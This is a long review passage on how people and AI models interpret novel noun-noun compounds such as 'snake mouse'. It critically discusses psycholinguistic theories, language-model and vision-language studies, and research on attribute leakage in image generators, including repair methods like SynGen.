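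Even so, people do seem able to reuse relations. In *Priming the interpretation of noun-noun combinations*, participants matched ambiguous phrases to pictures. They tended to choose a picture with the same relation as the one before, whether the two phrases shared a modifier, a head noun, or no words at all. This supports the idea that some relations are easier to find than others at a given moment, but it counts against tying relations only to the modifier.

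### One process and three constraints

Costello and Keane explain both kinds of interpretation with a single process. It builds candidate meanings from pieces of the two concepts and ranks them by three constraints:

- **Diagnosticity:** A good interpretation includes properties that set each concept apart from related ones. "A long, thin mouse" is better than "a scaly mouse", because lizards and fish have scales too. (The 1997 paper calls this constraint "inclusion".)
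- **Plausibility:** The pieces should go together in things people already know. "A mouse that snakes eat" is better than "a mouse that eats snakes".
- **Informativeness:** The interpretation should add something that neither noun conveys alone. "A mouse with a backbone" adds nothing.

The process builds candidate interpretations until it can't improve on them. It needs no special procedure for relations or properties, since either can satisfy all three constraints.

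The theory also covers interpretations that are hard to explain with the other accounts. Some people interpret "bed pencil" as a pencil case, which is neither a bed nor a pencil. Costello and Keane argue that familiar objects should occur as interpretations because something that already exists is maximally plausible. Other people reverse the phrase and describe a thin bed. The theory allows this if the bed takes on a diagnostic property of the pencil, so reversals should mostly be property interpretations. For example, someone who reverses "snake mouse" might describe a small, furry snake.

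To test these predictions, Costello and Keane showed students 24 new noun pairs and asked for every plausible meaning. The 19 students in the analysis gave 1,019 interpretations, an average of 2.24 per student for each phrase. Of these, 46% were relational, 33% were property interpretations and 15% were familiar objects. As predicted, most reversals involved properties. Phrases with an artefact as head noun also received more interpretations than those with a natural kind (2.36 against 2.12). The theory predicts this because artefacts have functions with several roles, so an elephant gun could be a gun for shooting elephants or a gun that an elephant fires.

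These results agree with the constraints but don't test them very directly. The difference between artefacts and natural kinds comes from an assumption about what people know that Wisniewski's account could also adopt. A larger problem is that the theory needs a way to measure diagnosticity and weigh it against the other constraints. Having no legs also distinguishes snakes from most animals, so diagnosticity alone doesn't explain why people would prefer a long mouse to a legless one. A defender of the theory could answer that a legless mouse is less plausible, but unless someone measures plausibility beforehand, the theory could explain the opposite preference just as easily.

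### Speed and reflection

Hampton and colleagues tested whether people's interpretations depend on how long they think. They wrote 25 ambiguous phrases, many based on comparisons that people had completed, such as "as strong as an ox". For example, "ox rope" can mean a strong rope or a rope for use with oxen. Twenty students wrote the first meaning that came to mind, as fast as they could. Another twenty read each word carefully, tried to form an image and gave the meaning they thought best.

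| Instructions | Relational interpretations | Property interpretations |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 12.6 | 8.0 |
| Slow, with imagery | 3.4 | 14.4 |

These are averages per student, out of 25. The remaining answers fitted neither category.

CARIN can explain the first row but has trouble with the second, because it predicts that people will settle on a reasonable relation, if one is available, however long they have. Hampton and colleagues therefore favour two processes, though they acknowledge that the dual-process account didn't predict the reversal either. They suggest that property interpretations require more knowledge of the modifier. To interpret "cheetah truck" as a fast truck, people have to think of how fast cheetahs are. Interpreting it as a truck for transporting cheetahs requires much less knowledge of cheetahs, since a truck can transport almost any animal.

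The slow group had both more time and an instruction to form images, so a second experiment was meant to separate the effects of the two. Forty-five students compared a relational and a property interpretation of each phrase on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers favoured the property interpretation. Average ratings were 2.86 with instructions to work fast, 2.96 with neutral instructions and 3.31 with instructions to form images. Only the last differed reliably from the midpoint of 3.

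But each student worked under all three instructions, and the first set may have influenced the others. In the first set alone, students preferred the relational interpretation for 13.1 of 22 phrases when working fast, 9.5 under neutral instructions and 7.5 when forming images. So time pressure and imagery probably both matter. (Some of the relational interpretations were rather weak. The alternative to a slow train for "snail train" was a line of marching snails. This could affect the overall balance, but not the shift between instructions, because the phrases rotated through all three.)

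CARIN could still be right about the first meaning people find, if they later replace it with a more interesting one. Under constraint theory, people who work fast might stop before they reach the best candidate, but the theory would still need to explain why the early candidates are so often relational. Most of the phrases paired very different things, such as cheetahs and trucks. If similarity speeds up comparison, time pressure should favour relational meanings less for phrases that pair more similar things, such as "snake mouse".

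### Which properties become active?

If a property interpretation replaces one value with another, the old value should become harder to access. One online experiment tested this with 200 people and 40 new phrases. People usually interpret half of these phrases through a property, such as "cherry swan", and the other half through a relation, such as "piano blanket". Participants judged whether each phrase made sense, then judged whether a string of letters was a word.

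After "cherry swan", the word people had to recognise named either a property the swan gains ("red") or one it loses ("white"). People took an average of 0.80 seconds to recognise words for gained properties and 0.85 seconds for lost ones. After relational phrases, the word named either part of the modifier ("keyboard") or an action typical of the head noun ("cover"). People recognised these about equally fast, in 0.76 and 0.75 seconds.

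The researchers ran a second experiment with 400 people, some of whom only checked that both nouns were words and had no reason to combine them. For the property phrases, the gap was 0.06 seconds among people who combined the nouns and 0.01 among those who didn't. This suggests the gap comes from combining the nouns rather than from reading them. However, the statistical test of whether the whole pattern depended on combining was borderline (*p* = 0.07), and the researchers had to exclude about half the responses.

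The results fit the idea that people replace a property of the head noun. They don't show that people found the replacement by comparing the two concepts, because the test came after they had interpreted the phrase. Any process that produces the interpretation "red swan" might make "white" less accessible. The evidence about role filling is even weaker, because response times after relational phrases were about the same whether or not people had combined the nouns.

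### Predictions for a model trained on text

Relation frequency could matter even more for a language model than for people, because the model learns from patterns in text. If CARIN describes how the model works, the model should interpret "snake mouse" most easily through whichever relation is most common for "snake", and it should still favor that relation when the second noun changes. A model that interprets "flower man" and "flower painting" equally easily through different relations must also be using the head noun. Researchers should count the relations in a large sample of text, preferably the model's own training data, because the original method was so inaccurate for "servant".

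The dual-process account predicts that property interpretations become more common as the two nouns become more similar, from "snake box" to "snake mouse" to "snake lizard". The model should also adapt the property to the head noun. If asked how long a snake mouse is, it should give a length that would be surprising for a mouse but not typical of a snake. Pictures are harder to interpret. An image generator might cover a mouse in snakeskin because it combined the concepts badly, or because of attribute leakage, in which a word's property appears on something the word doesn't describe.

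A researcher could also give Hampton and colleagues' instructions to a language model, asking it either to give the first meaning that comes to mind or to describe each thing and reflect before answering. A shift towards property interpretations would match the human result, but it wouldn't show that the model forms images, since writing about cheetahs could also make their speed more relevant. Each phrase would need a separate conversation, because earlier phrases might influence a model as easily as they influence people. Wisniewski and Love found that ten phrases with only one kind of interpretation influenced how people understood a later, ambiguous phrase such as "spear chisel".

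Constraint theory predicts that the model will transfer the property that best distinguishes the modifier. A cactus fish should be prickly, not just green, because most plants are green. But a model could get such phrases right by remembering common comparisons. For example, it could interpret "ox rope" as strong rope because it has seen the phrase "strong as an ox". To avoid this problem, a researcher could invent three green plants, of which only the dax is prickly, and ask what a "dax fish" is. In a second version, all three plants would be prickly and only the dax would be green. A model that follows the constraint should change its answer from a prickly fish to a green one.

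## Do models interpret new pairs of nouns as people do?

Invented words help to show whether a model is combining meanings or recalling them, because it can't have read what a "dax fish" is. Li, Carlson and Potts (2022) used them to test GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT, in *Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds*. (A noun compound is a phrase such as "snake mouse".) GPT-3 interpreted new pairs of real nouns much as people do, but it did badly with invented words.

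The linguist Beth Levin and colleagues identified the human pattern in a 2019 study. When the head noun names an artefact, people usually take the modifier to describe how someone makes or uses it, so a stew skillet is a skillet for cooking stew. When the head noun names a natural kind, they usually take the modifier to describe an essential property, such as where it grows, so a swamp squash is a squash that grows in a swamp.

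GPT-3 explained Levin's 38 compounds under three prompts and four levels of randomness. The researchers sorted its explanations by relation without knowing which prompt or level had produced them. The mix of relations correlated with the human mix at up to 0.93. New compounds that shared no words with Levin's gave similar results, so GPT-3 probably hadn't just memorised the published data. But the comparison used only a few broad classes of relation, and most explanations fell into a single type, the purpose of the thing, which makes the 0.93 less impressive.

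The researchers then replaced the nouns with nonsense strings. One prompt defined "gmtomflxri" as a tropical yellow fruit and "putrlv" as a piece of furniture, and GPT-3 had to explain what a "gmtomflxri putrlv" is (in effect, a banana table). The correlation with the human pattern fell to 0.105. According to the published percentages, about 41% of GPT-3's usable explanations described making or using the thing when the head noun was an artefact, compared with 55% when it was a natural kind, whereas people give such explanations more often for artefacts. GPT-3 also sometimes treated the modifier as the head noun, describing the banana table as a banana.

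This suggests that GPT-3 relied on what it had learned about particular words, such as "skillet", and had no general rule about artefacts and natural kinds. But the researchers didn't give the nonsense versions to people, who might also lose track of two unpronounceable strings. GPT-3 also made some errors by copying the worked example in the prompt, such as defining a "cider nut" as a coffee bean.

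### Explaining rare compounds

In *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile*, Coil and Shwartz (2023) showed GPT-3 ten examples and asked it to explain compounds in its own words. Crowd workers accepted 95.6% of its explanations of 110 established compounds, such as "access road". For 105 rare compounds, such as "chocolate crocodile", they accepted 83.8% of GPT-3's explanations and only 73.3% of those written by other crowd workers.

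The human score is probably too low. The writers earned 12 cents per phrase, so they had good reason to hurry, and Coil and Shwartz found that the judges had rejected a fair number of reasonable answers. If the percentages count one answer per phrase, the gap is only 11 phrases. However, GPT-3's failures were sometimes strange. It once described a chocolate crocodile as a large, aggressive reptile native to Africa, without mentioning chocolate.

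Coil and Shwartz measured how much GPT-3 was repeating by searching C4, a large collection of web text, for runs of three, four or five words from its explanations. Between 34% and 94% of the runs appeared there, depending on their length and the set of compounds. Coil and Shwartz conclude that GPT-3's success comes largely from copying definitions or parts of them.

In the paper's own figures for rare compounds, however, incorrect explanations overlapped with the web more than correct ones did. Correct explanations supplied 97% of the runs of words that also occur on the web for established compounds, and 80% for rare ones. These figures are close to the share of explanations that were correct (96% and 84%), so overlap is weak evidence of whether an explanation is right. Short runs such as "a type of food that" will also appear on the web whoever writes them. Measuring the overlap for the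 human explanations too would have helped.

*Meaning creation in novel noun-noun compounds* (2023) collected people's unconstrained interpretations of phrases such as "devil salary". Three older language models, GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, could predict whether people would find a compound interpretable and, to some extent, how much effort interpreting it would take. They were not sensitive to subtler grammatical differences between interpretations. These predictions are only indirect evidence about how models interpret compounds, because a model can predict that a phrase will make sense to people without interpreting it as they do.

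### Choosing a relation from a list

A model can explain a compound fluently even though it may poorly understand the relation between the nouns. Rambelli, Chersoni and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Interpret Noun-Noun Compounds?*, therefore made models choose among nine paraphrases, which differed, for example, in whether olive oil is "composed of" olives or "part of" them. They tested the open models Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, each with seven billion parameters.

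They used two methods. One was to ask the model directly. The other was to compute the surprisal of each paraphrase, which for a sentence of *T* tokens (words or pieces of words) is

−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(token | preceding tokens)

and to count the model as correct if the right paraphrase had the lowest value. On 668 established compounds, the models were correct 38 to 45% of the time by surprisal, where guessing would give 11%. When asked directly, Mistral reached 59%. The format mattered a great deal, since Llama 2 fell from 41% to 18% when the prompt contained three worked examples instead of one.

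The researchers made 64 new compounds by replacing one noun with a more general word. "Apple orchard", for instance, became "pome orchard" or "apple parcel". A model that generalizes from the old compound to the new one should choose the same relation for both. Mistral did so 57.8% of the time when the new compound kept the head noun and 46.9% of the time when it kept the modifier.

That result bears on CARIN, the theory that people work out how two nouns are related from how the modifier has been used before. A model that worked this way should do better when the modifier stays the same. Mistral did worse, and so did most of the other models when the researchers used surprisal as the measure. The evidence is thin, though, because the study used few compounds and some of them are odd English. For example, someone who reads "apple parcel" will probably think of a package rather than a piece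 of land with apple trees.

Other answers marked wrong look reasonable. For "glove container", which came from "glove box", the expected paraphrase was "a container that contains gloves", but Mistral chose "a container intended for gloves". It tended to choose "intended for", perhaps because the phrase suits almost any object. Ye, Tu and Pustejovsky, in *Enhanced Noun-Noun Compound Interpretation through Textual Enrichment*, criticise multiple-choice tests because the options describe relations vaguely and the tests can't handle compounds with several valid meanings.

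### Reading the relation out of word vectors

A researcher can look for the unstated relation in a model's vectors instead of asking the model questions. Ciapparelli, Zarbo and Marelli (2025), in *Conceptual Combination in Large Language Models*, did this with BERT and a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They reasoned that if the vector for "snowman" already contains the relation "made of", stating the relation should change little. The method has three steps.

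1. Obtain the model's contextual vector for the compound, such as "snowman".
2. Replace the compound with a paraphrase, such as "man made of snow" or "man for snow", and measure how much the vector changes.
3. Compare the change with people's ratings of how plausible the paraphrase is.

The more plausible people found a paraphrase, the less it changed the vector. This relationship held for both established and new compounds but was much weaker for new ones. Ciapparelli's doctoral thesis, *Multiple Routes to Conceptual Combination*, which includes related experiments, reports that large language models did markedly better than simpler models on familiar compounds but worse on new ones. Ciapparelli concludes that large models have difficulty when a phrase requires genuine combination.

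The simpler models start with one fixed vector per word, based on the words that tend to occur near it, and apply a learned rule for combining two vectors. In CAOSS, which the thesis uses in other chapters, the vector for a compound is

*c* = *Mu* + *Hv*

where *u* is the vector for the modifier, *v* is the vector for the head noun, and *M* and *H* are matrices that the model learns from several thousand established compounds. *M* captures what usually happens to a word when it becomes a modifier, and *H* does the same for head nouns. Such a model has no stored answer for a new compound, so it has to compute one from the parts. *Understanding Karma Police* found that models of this general type can predict how plausible people find a compound, including compounds that are new.

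That training may explain part of their advantage. CAOSS learns specifically to turn two nouns into a compound, whereas Llama 2 learns to predict the next word and may not need to represent the relation as soon as it processes the second noun. *Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models* (Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. It tested four models that process text from left to right, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, on sets of compounds such as "gas lamp", "battery lamp" and "cabin lamp". A gas lamp and a battery lamp both use the thing named by the modifier, so if a model represents that relation, their vectors should be more alike than those for a gas lamp and a cabin lamp. The vectors reflected the shared relation most clearly at the word after the compound, such as "and" or "but". A test that examines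 only the compound's vectors could therefore underestimate how well the model represents the relation.

Kendrick and colleagues also trained a linear regression to predict people's judgements from the vectors. The judgements came from an earlier study, in which 34 people judged how well each of 18 relations suited each of 60 compounds. Kendrick and colleagues then tested whether the regression could match two compounds left out of training to the right sets of judgements, which guessing would do half the time.

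With Llama 3.2 and Phi-1, the regression did about as well when the model read the nouns in separate sentences, such as "It is a mountain" and "It is a stream". The model couldn't have combined nouns it never read together, so the regression was probably using regularities, such as the tendency of place nouns to give locations, much as Maguire and colleagues suggested people do. With GPT-2 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the regression did better when the model read the nouns together, which is stronger evidence that those models combined them. Finding a relation in a model's vectors therefore doesn't by itself show that the model derived it by combining the nouns.

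A model may also represent a combination well but still answer badly. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) found that models reliably develop compositional representations of adjective-noun phrases but don't use them consistently in tasks. The weak results for BERT may also be out of date. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) reports that current embedding models, which turn text into vectors, are significantly more compositional than BERT, and that a linear rule can predict the vector for a two-word phrase from the vectors for its parts.

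### Like a native speaker or a learner?

Rambelli and Bolognesi (2025), in *How analogy drives language comprehension*, compared a newer model, Qwen3 (30 billion parameters), with 24 native English speakers and 34 Italian high school students. The people chose among seven relations for 126 established compounds and 126 new ones. As before, the new compounds came from replacing a noun with a more general word, so "rice bowl" became "nutrient bowl".

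Native speakers mostly agreed with each other, while learners' answers varied. For "product jug", native speakers preferred the meaning "a jug for a product", and learners preferred "a jug made of a product". Qwen's choices resembled native speakers' for established compounds and learners' for new ones. Rambelli and Bolognesi suggest that Qwen has memorized the established compounds and combines the new ones literally, as learners do.

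But Qwen might also resemble the learners just because its answers to new compounds were erratic. Its answers were consistent across three runs only 74% of the time. It interpreted "container phone" as a phone that uses a container, by analogy with "voice mail" and "measuring cup", which were both among the examples illustrating the seven relations. It then suggested that the container might be for data storage. Qwen seems to have fitted the phrase to a pattern in the examples and then produced a meaning to match, though a native speaker might do no better with such a strange phrase.

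Two studies in other languages also found that models differ from people or make errors. *Can AI mimic the human ability to define neologisms?* (2025) had Greek speakers and AI models choose definitions for invented Greek words, including compounds. It suggests that AI captures the most common human interpretation but misses the variety of human answers, a problem also seen with phrases like "homemade cat". Qiu, Chersoni and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Put to the Test on Chinese Noun Compounds*, found that the best Chinese model, Qwen-plus, chose the right relation from a detailed list only about a third of the time. This figure isn't comparable with Mistral's 59%, because a longer and more detailed list makes the task harder for anyone.

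There seem to be no published results comparing the strongest current models with people on new English compounds. GPT-3's difficulty with nonsense words is weak evidence about models several generations later.

### Do models prefer relations or properties?

Nobody seems to have counted how often models give relational and property interpretations of the same new phrases. Most of the multiple-choice tests couldn't measure this, because their options are all relations such as "contains" and "uses". A model that interpreted a snake mouse as a long, thin mouse would have no matching option.

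Free explanations would be more useful, and the ones that Coil and Shwartz collected could be a starting point, though sorting them would take some care. Coil and Shwartz gloss "chocolate crocodile" as a crocodile-shaped chocolate, which looks like a property interpretation with the nouns reversed, because the chocolate takes the crocodile's shape. The same object can be described as "a crocodile made of chocolate", which is a relational interpretation with the nouns in the usual order. A comparison with people would therefore work better with phrases like "cheetah truck", whose two interpretations describe different things.

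### Matching new compounds to pictures

Pictures make the difference between interpretations easier to see, but the main test for vision-language models uses only one interpretation of each compound. *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Compound Nouns?* (Kumar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) introduces this test, called COMPUN, which is built from 400 common compounds. For each compound, the model has to pick the right image out of three. The other two show the separate nouns, so for "snow ball" they would show snow and a ball.

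People chose correctly 96% of the time. CLIP, the image-caption matching model, scored 78%, and the best model with a simple prompt scored 84%. When the researchers added five example captions written by GPT-4 for each compound to the prompts, CLIP's accuracy rose to 86.5%. With the nouns in reverse order, it fell to 41%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Kumar and colleagues take this drop as a sign that CLIP has some understanding of how the nouns relate. But reversing a common compound also produces a phrase that is rare in CLIP's training data, so accuracy would also drop if the model relied on recall.

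They also report that CLIP made the most mistakes on compounds whose image clearly shows only one of the nouns, such as "coffee grain", and conclude that it has trouble when one noun acts as a property of the other. However, these compounds make up 199 of the 400, so they would account for the most mistakes even if CLIP did equally well on every kind of compound.

Ciapparelli's thesis tested which of two interpretations people prefer for 80 new compounds, such as "doughnut pizza". For each compound, DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, drew a property interpretation (such as a pizza with a hole in the middle) and a relational one (such as a pizza with doughnuts on top). The 160 participants in the analysis read each phrase, had a few seconds to imagine the thing, and then chose the image closer to what they had imagined. They preferred the property interpretation for 47 compounds and the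 relational one for 31, with two ties. This slight preference is weak evidence about new compounds in general, because Ciapparelli wrote the phrases to cover the whole range, from "leopard blanket" at the property end to "walnut bread" at the relational end.

The thesis then tested whether the words alone could predict people's choices. CAOSS computed a vector for "doughnut pizza", and a linear function, trained on photographs of familiar things, turned it into a predicted image vector. People chose the image closer to the prediction 52.5% of the time, which is slightly but reliably better than guessing. When both images showed the same interpretation, the prediction was no better than guessing. A vector for the head noun worked better than the combined vector, so CAOSS's learned rule for combining words didn't help predict what a new thing looks like.

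DALL-E 3 could evidently draw both kinds of interpretation, but each interpretation had its own prompt, and a person chose the usable images. The experiment therefore doesn't show which interpretation DALL-E 3 would draw if the prompt were just "doughnut pizza".

Studies of blending leave the same question open. *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation* (2024) gave Stable Diffusion a mixture of two concepts' vectors. With an equal mixture, about 62% of the images blended the concepts, although the model hadn't been trained to do this. "Calf" and "cave" appeared as separate things in one image, and "armour" and "spider" could produce an armoured spider, which looks like a property interpretation. People rarely interpret noun pairs as hybrids, but these results don't show that Stable Diffusion interprets them differently, because a mixture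 of vectors has no head noun or word order to indicate which concept should modify the other.

In *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, people ranked images of pairs such as turtle and broccoli by how well each one captured a coherent hybrid. The rankings compare ways of making hybrids, so they can't show whether people would have imagined a hybrid in the first place.

A researcher could give an image generator each of Ciapparelli's compounds with no other text, ask people which interpretation each image shows, and compare the results with the interpretations people chose for the same compound. Human preferences range from strongly favoring one interpretation to strongly favoring the other. A generator that always treated the first noun as an ingredient, putting doughnuts on the pizza and walnuts in the bread, would therefore match people on some phrases and clearly fail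 on others.

### How new is a new compound?

A model can interpret a pair of nouns well by combining their meanings or, if the pair appeared in its training data, by recalling an interpretation. Researchers rarely have that data, so they use other ways to find pairs that are probably new to the model.

| Study | Source of the phrases | Check for novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Carlson and Potts | Nonsense strings with definitions | None needed for the strings |
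| Coil and Shwartz | Rare noun pairs from books and tweets | Low frequency in C4 (up to 250 occurrences for those from tweets) |
| Rambelli and colleagues (2024) | Established compounds with one noun replaced | Fewer than 30 occurrences in a large web collection |
| Ciapparelli (picture experiment) | Written by hand | At most one occurrence in 2.8 billion words |

A phrase that occurs 250 times in C4 is rare but hardly new, since a single clear explanation could give a model an interpretation to reproduce. Even a phrase that occurs nowhere may closely resemble a familiar one. Anyone who knows what a chocolate bunny is can work out "chocolate crocodile" by changing the animal. Replacing a noun with a more general word deliberately preserves this resemblance, so a model that interprets "birthday dessert" correctly may be relying only on what it learned about "birthday cake".

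Published examples also stop being new. A 2023 paper has "chocolate crocodile" in its title and explains the phrase, and Kumar and colleagues print five captions about a chocolate crocodile. "Cactus fish" has appeared in psychology papers for much longer. A current model may have been trained on the expected answers and the arguments for them. *Revisiting a Pain in the Neck* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises the same worry, because its broad benchmark includes noun compounds but draws on existing collections of phrases.

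Recalling a phrase's meaning is sometimes better than combining its nouns. A generator that draws a potato on a couch for "couch potato" has combined the nouns sensibly but missed the phrase's established meaning. Kurtyigit, Frassinelli and colleagues (2025), in *A Couch Potato is not a Potato on a Couch*, had to develop special prompting strategies to get suitable images of compounds whose meaning doesn't follow from their parts.

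People may use analogy too. They find a relation more easily when they have just used it for another phrase, and they may well understand a chocolate crocodile by thinking of a chocolate bunny. To test whether a model can do more than draw analogies, a researcher would need new phrases for which the most similar familiar phrases suggest the wrong relation. Frequency counts can't identify such phrases, so people would have to interpret the candidates first.

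## Why do image generators put attributes on the wrong object?

Image generators sometimes give one object in a prompt a property that belongs to another, an error called attribute leakage. Given the prompt "a fish and a gold ingot", OpenAI's DALL-E 2 (2022) drew the ingot next to a golden fish. "Gold" should describe only the ingot, because "and" joins two separate phrases, whereas in a phrase like "snake mouse" one noun is supposed to change the other.

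Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, compared such errors with a principle that people follow without noticing, which is that each word in a sentence has one role. Once "gold" describes the ingot, it can't also describe the fish. ("A gold fish and ingot" can mean that both are gold, but there the grammar allows it.) DALL-E 2 broke the principle in three ways:

- It drew one word as two objects. "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" produced both the animal and a baseball bat. Across 17 prompts of this kind, about 80% of the images showed both meanings.
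- It applied one describing word to two objects, as with the golden fish. Across six prompts, the shared property appeared in 97.2% of the images, compared with 15.2% for control prompts such as "a fish and an ingot".
- It used the name of one object to describe another. "A zebra and a street" produced a street with a zebra crossing. Across ten prompts, this happened in 92.5% of the images, compared with 6.6% for the controls.

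The researchers picked prompts that provoke the error, so these rates are presumably far higher than in ordinary use. They also made only 12 images per prompt. The golden fish result is still convincing, because none of its 12 control images contained a golden fish. The zebra crossing result is less convincing, because its control was "a zebra and a gravel street", and gravel streets rarely have crossings anyway. "A horse and a street" would have tested the zebra's influence better.

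Leakage can happen even when the ambiguous word isn't in the prompt. "A tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" produced both kinds of crane, and sometimes blurred the boundary between bird and machine. "A bird and a construction site" didn't have this effect. So at least some leakage seems to happen between concepts, after the model has encoded what the words describe.

### How the words get mixed

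Given the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", a generator can go wrong at several stages, starting with the text encoder. In CLIP's encoder, a word's vector can take in information only from the words before it, so the vector for "cup" can pick up traces of "red", but the vector for "apple" can't pick up "blue". If this were an important source of errors, the second object should suffer more. Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *TIE*, sorted 220 images made from prompts of this form and found that the second object's colour was missing or wrong considerably more often than the first's.

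Some mixing of information between words is necessary, though. In one experiment, Hong and colleagues kept information about the colour word from reaching other words' vectors in the encoder's first layer. The generator's rate of failing to draw what the prompt described rose by 58.5 percentage points. Doing the same in a middle layer raised it by only 1 point. Blocking function words in the first layer changed the vectors 8.4 times as much but raised the failure rate by only 1.5 points. Colour information seems to enter other words' vectors in the earliest layers and to reach the image largely through them.

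The encoder links colours to objects mainly by how close the words are. If you pick a correct pair (such as "red" and "apple") and an incorrect pair (such as "red" and "cup") at random, attention in the first layer is stronger between the words in the correct pair about 97% of the time. But the words in correct pairs tend to be closer together. When Hong and colleagues compared pairs at equal distances, the figure fell to about 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

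This can't fully explain the misplaced attributes. In "a fish and a gold ingot", "fish" comes before "gold", so in an encoder like CLIP's, nothing about gold can enter the vector for "fish". But DALL-E 2 relied on a single CLIP vector for the whole prompt, and its developers suspected that such vectors don't record which property belongs to which object.

The correct links between attributes and objects can also form late. Toker and colleagues generated images from the text encoder's intermediate layers. In Deep Floyd, which uses the T5 encoder, two coloured objects had the correct colours only in images from the last few layers. In a separate test with natural captions that contained two nouns, an object that had appeared in one layer's image disappeared in a later one 11.9% of the time, as the other object replaced it.

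In the same test, T5 and CLIP differed in which noun appeared first. In T5, the noun higher in the sentence's grammatical structure appeared first in about half the prompts and the other noun in about a third, regardless of word order. In CLIP, the noun mentioned first usually appeared first, regardless of its grammatical role. A generator with T5 should therefore make fewer errors that depend on word order.

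### How the picture gets mixed

A researcher can map how strongly each region of the unfinished image draws on each word through cross-attention. The maps for "red" and "apple" should cover one area and those for "blue" and "cup" another. If the map for "red" also covers the area that becomes the cup, the cup may turn out red. In *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models*, Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) examined these maps in Stable Diffusion 1.4 for "a red crown and a golden strawberry". At first, while the image was still noise, the maps for all four words overlapped.

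Starting noise matters because it may contain two areas that suit an apple and a cup, or only one. *TIAM* (2024) found that some noise patterns consistently led to better images, even for objects outside the original tests. It also found that most generators could colour one object correctly but did worse as prompts added more objects.

The generator can also leave out the cup. Hong and colleagues traced some of these omissions to the encoder. CLIP's vectors all lean towards a common average direction, and the closer a word's vector lies to that direction, the less distinctive the word is. Words later in the prompt tend to lie closer to it. To test whether this causes failures, the researchers turned the vectors for objects and colours slightly towards the average direction, which raised the failure rate from 27.3% to 35.7%. Turning them away lowered it to 22.3%, while turns of the same size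 in random directions made hardly any difference.

Omitting the cup might also cause leakage, though at most a little, as one of the repairs below shows. Without a cup, "blue" would have no object to describe and could colour the apple instead.

### Amplifying the stray red

Maps like these show where a word has influence, but not how the model uses it. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) therefore traced the computation inside FLUX.1, a newer kind of generator in which text and image exchange information at every layer. They trained small networks to imitate parts of the model using "features", each of which responds to something recognisable, such as red areas of an image. They could then calculate which earlier features raise or lower a given later feature.

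For "a red apple and a blue cup", most of the text features that contributed to the image's blue feature were about blue, as expected. But on some runs, a few red features also contributed, with 10 to 100 times less influence than the main ones. The researchers suspected that these red features cause leakage, so they multiplied them by 30. They tested this on 16 prompts that each described a red object and a blue one, using five starting noises per prompt. The blue object turned red in 25% of the images. In another 62.5%, it stayed blue but its surroundings turned red. Multiplying by 100 gave similar results.

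The experiment shows that these features can cause leakage, but it doesn't show that they cause it in normal use. In the published example, the cup was blue until the researchers made a red feature 30 times stronger, which might well turn something red wherever the feature came from. A more informative experiment would suppress the stray features in images where the colour had leaked without intervention, and test whether the cup turned blue.

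Mazur and colleagues did something like this for a related error. FLUX.1 often draws "a white stop sign" as red, because the words "stop sign" activate features associated with red things. Across eight prompts of this type, only 36.2% of images had the requested colour. Suppressing the image's red feature raised this to 56.2%, and also suppressing three associated text features raised it to 82.1%, but 13.8% of the objects became unrecognisable, including every blue strawberry. So an object's name can introduce a colour as effectively as a colour word does. In "a red apple and a blue cup", "apple" probably contributes some of the red too, which would also explain how the word "zebra" can lead a generator to draw stripes on a street.

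The prompt's effect also depends on timing. The version of FLUX.1 studied makes an image in four steps. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them in the last two never removed it. If the model puts a colour in the wrong place early on, the prompt can do little to move it later.

### Using grammar to separate the colours

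Rassin and colleagues (2023) used the attention maps to repair the error. Their method, SynGen, works without retraining the generator:

1. A standard grammar parser finds the pairs that belong together, here "red" with "apple" and "blue" with "cup".
2. During the first 25 of 50 steps, SynGen measures how far each word's map overlaps with the others.
3. It then adjusts the unfinished image slightly, so that maps within a pair overlap more and maps from different pairs overlap less.

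The distance between two maps *p* and *q*, each scaled to add up to one, is

*D*(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *q*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For the pair "red apple", SynGen tries to minimise

*D*(red, apple) − the average of ½[*D*(red, *u*) + *D*(apple, *u*)]

where the average runs over every word *u* outside the pair. It does the same for "blue cup" and adds the two results. Intervening for fewer steps left too many errors, and intervening for more blurred the picture.

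People then checked the images. The table shows results for 177 simple prompts, such as "a pink clock and a brown chair". Attend-and-Excite is an earlier fix that strengthens attention to whichever object has the least, regardless of which colour goes with it.

| Method | Properties on the right object | Properties on a wrong object | Objects missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 59.1% | 68.6% | 20.6% |
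| Attend-and-Excite | 81.9% | 63.8% | 1.4% |
| SynGen | 94.8% | 23.8% | 2.8% |

The first two columns can add up to more than 100% because a property can appear on both the right object and a wrong one. In Stable Diffusion, this must have happened to at least 28% of the properties. So the generator often copies a colour, as with the golden fish, rather than swapping two colours or moving one.

Attend-and-Excite almost eliminated missing objects but hardly reduced misplaced properties, so missing objects can't be the main cause of misplaced properties. SynGen reduced misplaced properties by about two thirds, which suggests that overlapping attention maps are a large part of the problem. SynGen did not change the text encoder, so despite any mixing there, the encoder's vectors must still have contained enough information for the generator to colour most objects correctly once their maps were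 separated.

This doesn't show why the maps overlap. The parser supplies the grammar from outside, so SynGen could be making up for an encoder that failed to pass it on. Hong and colleagues instead edited only the encoder's vectors, and this also produced images that matched their prompts better. Both interventions help, probably because poor encoding makes the maps more likely to overlap and the overlap then lets the colour spread.

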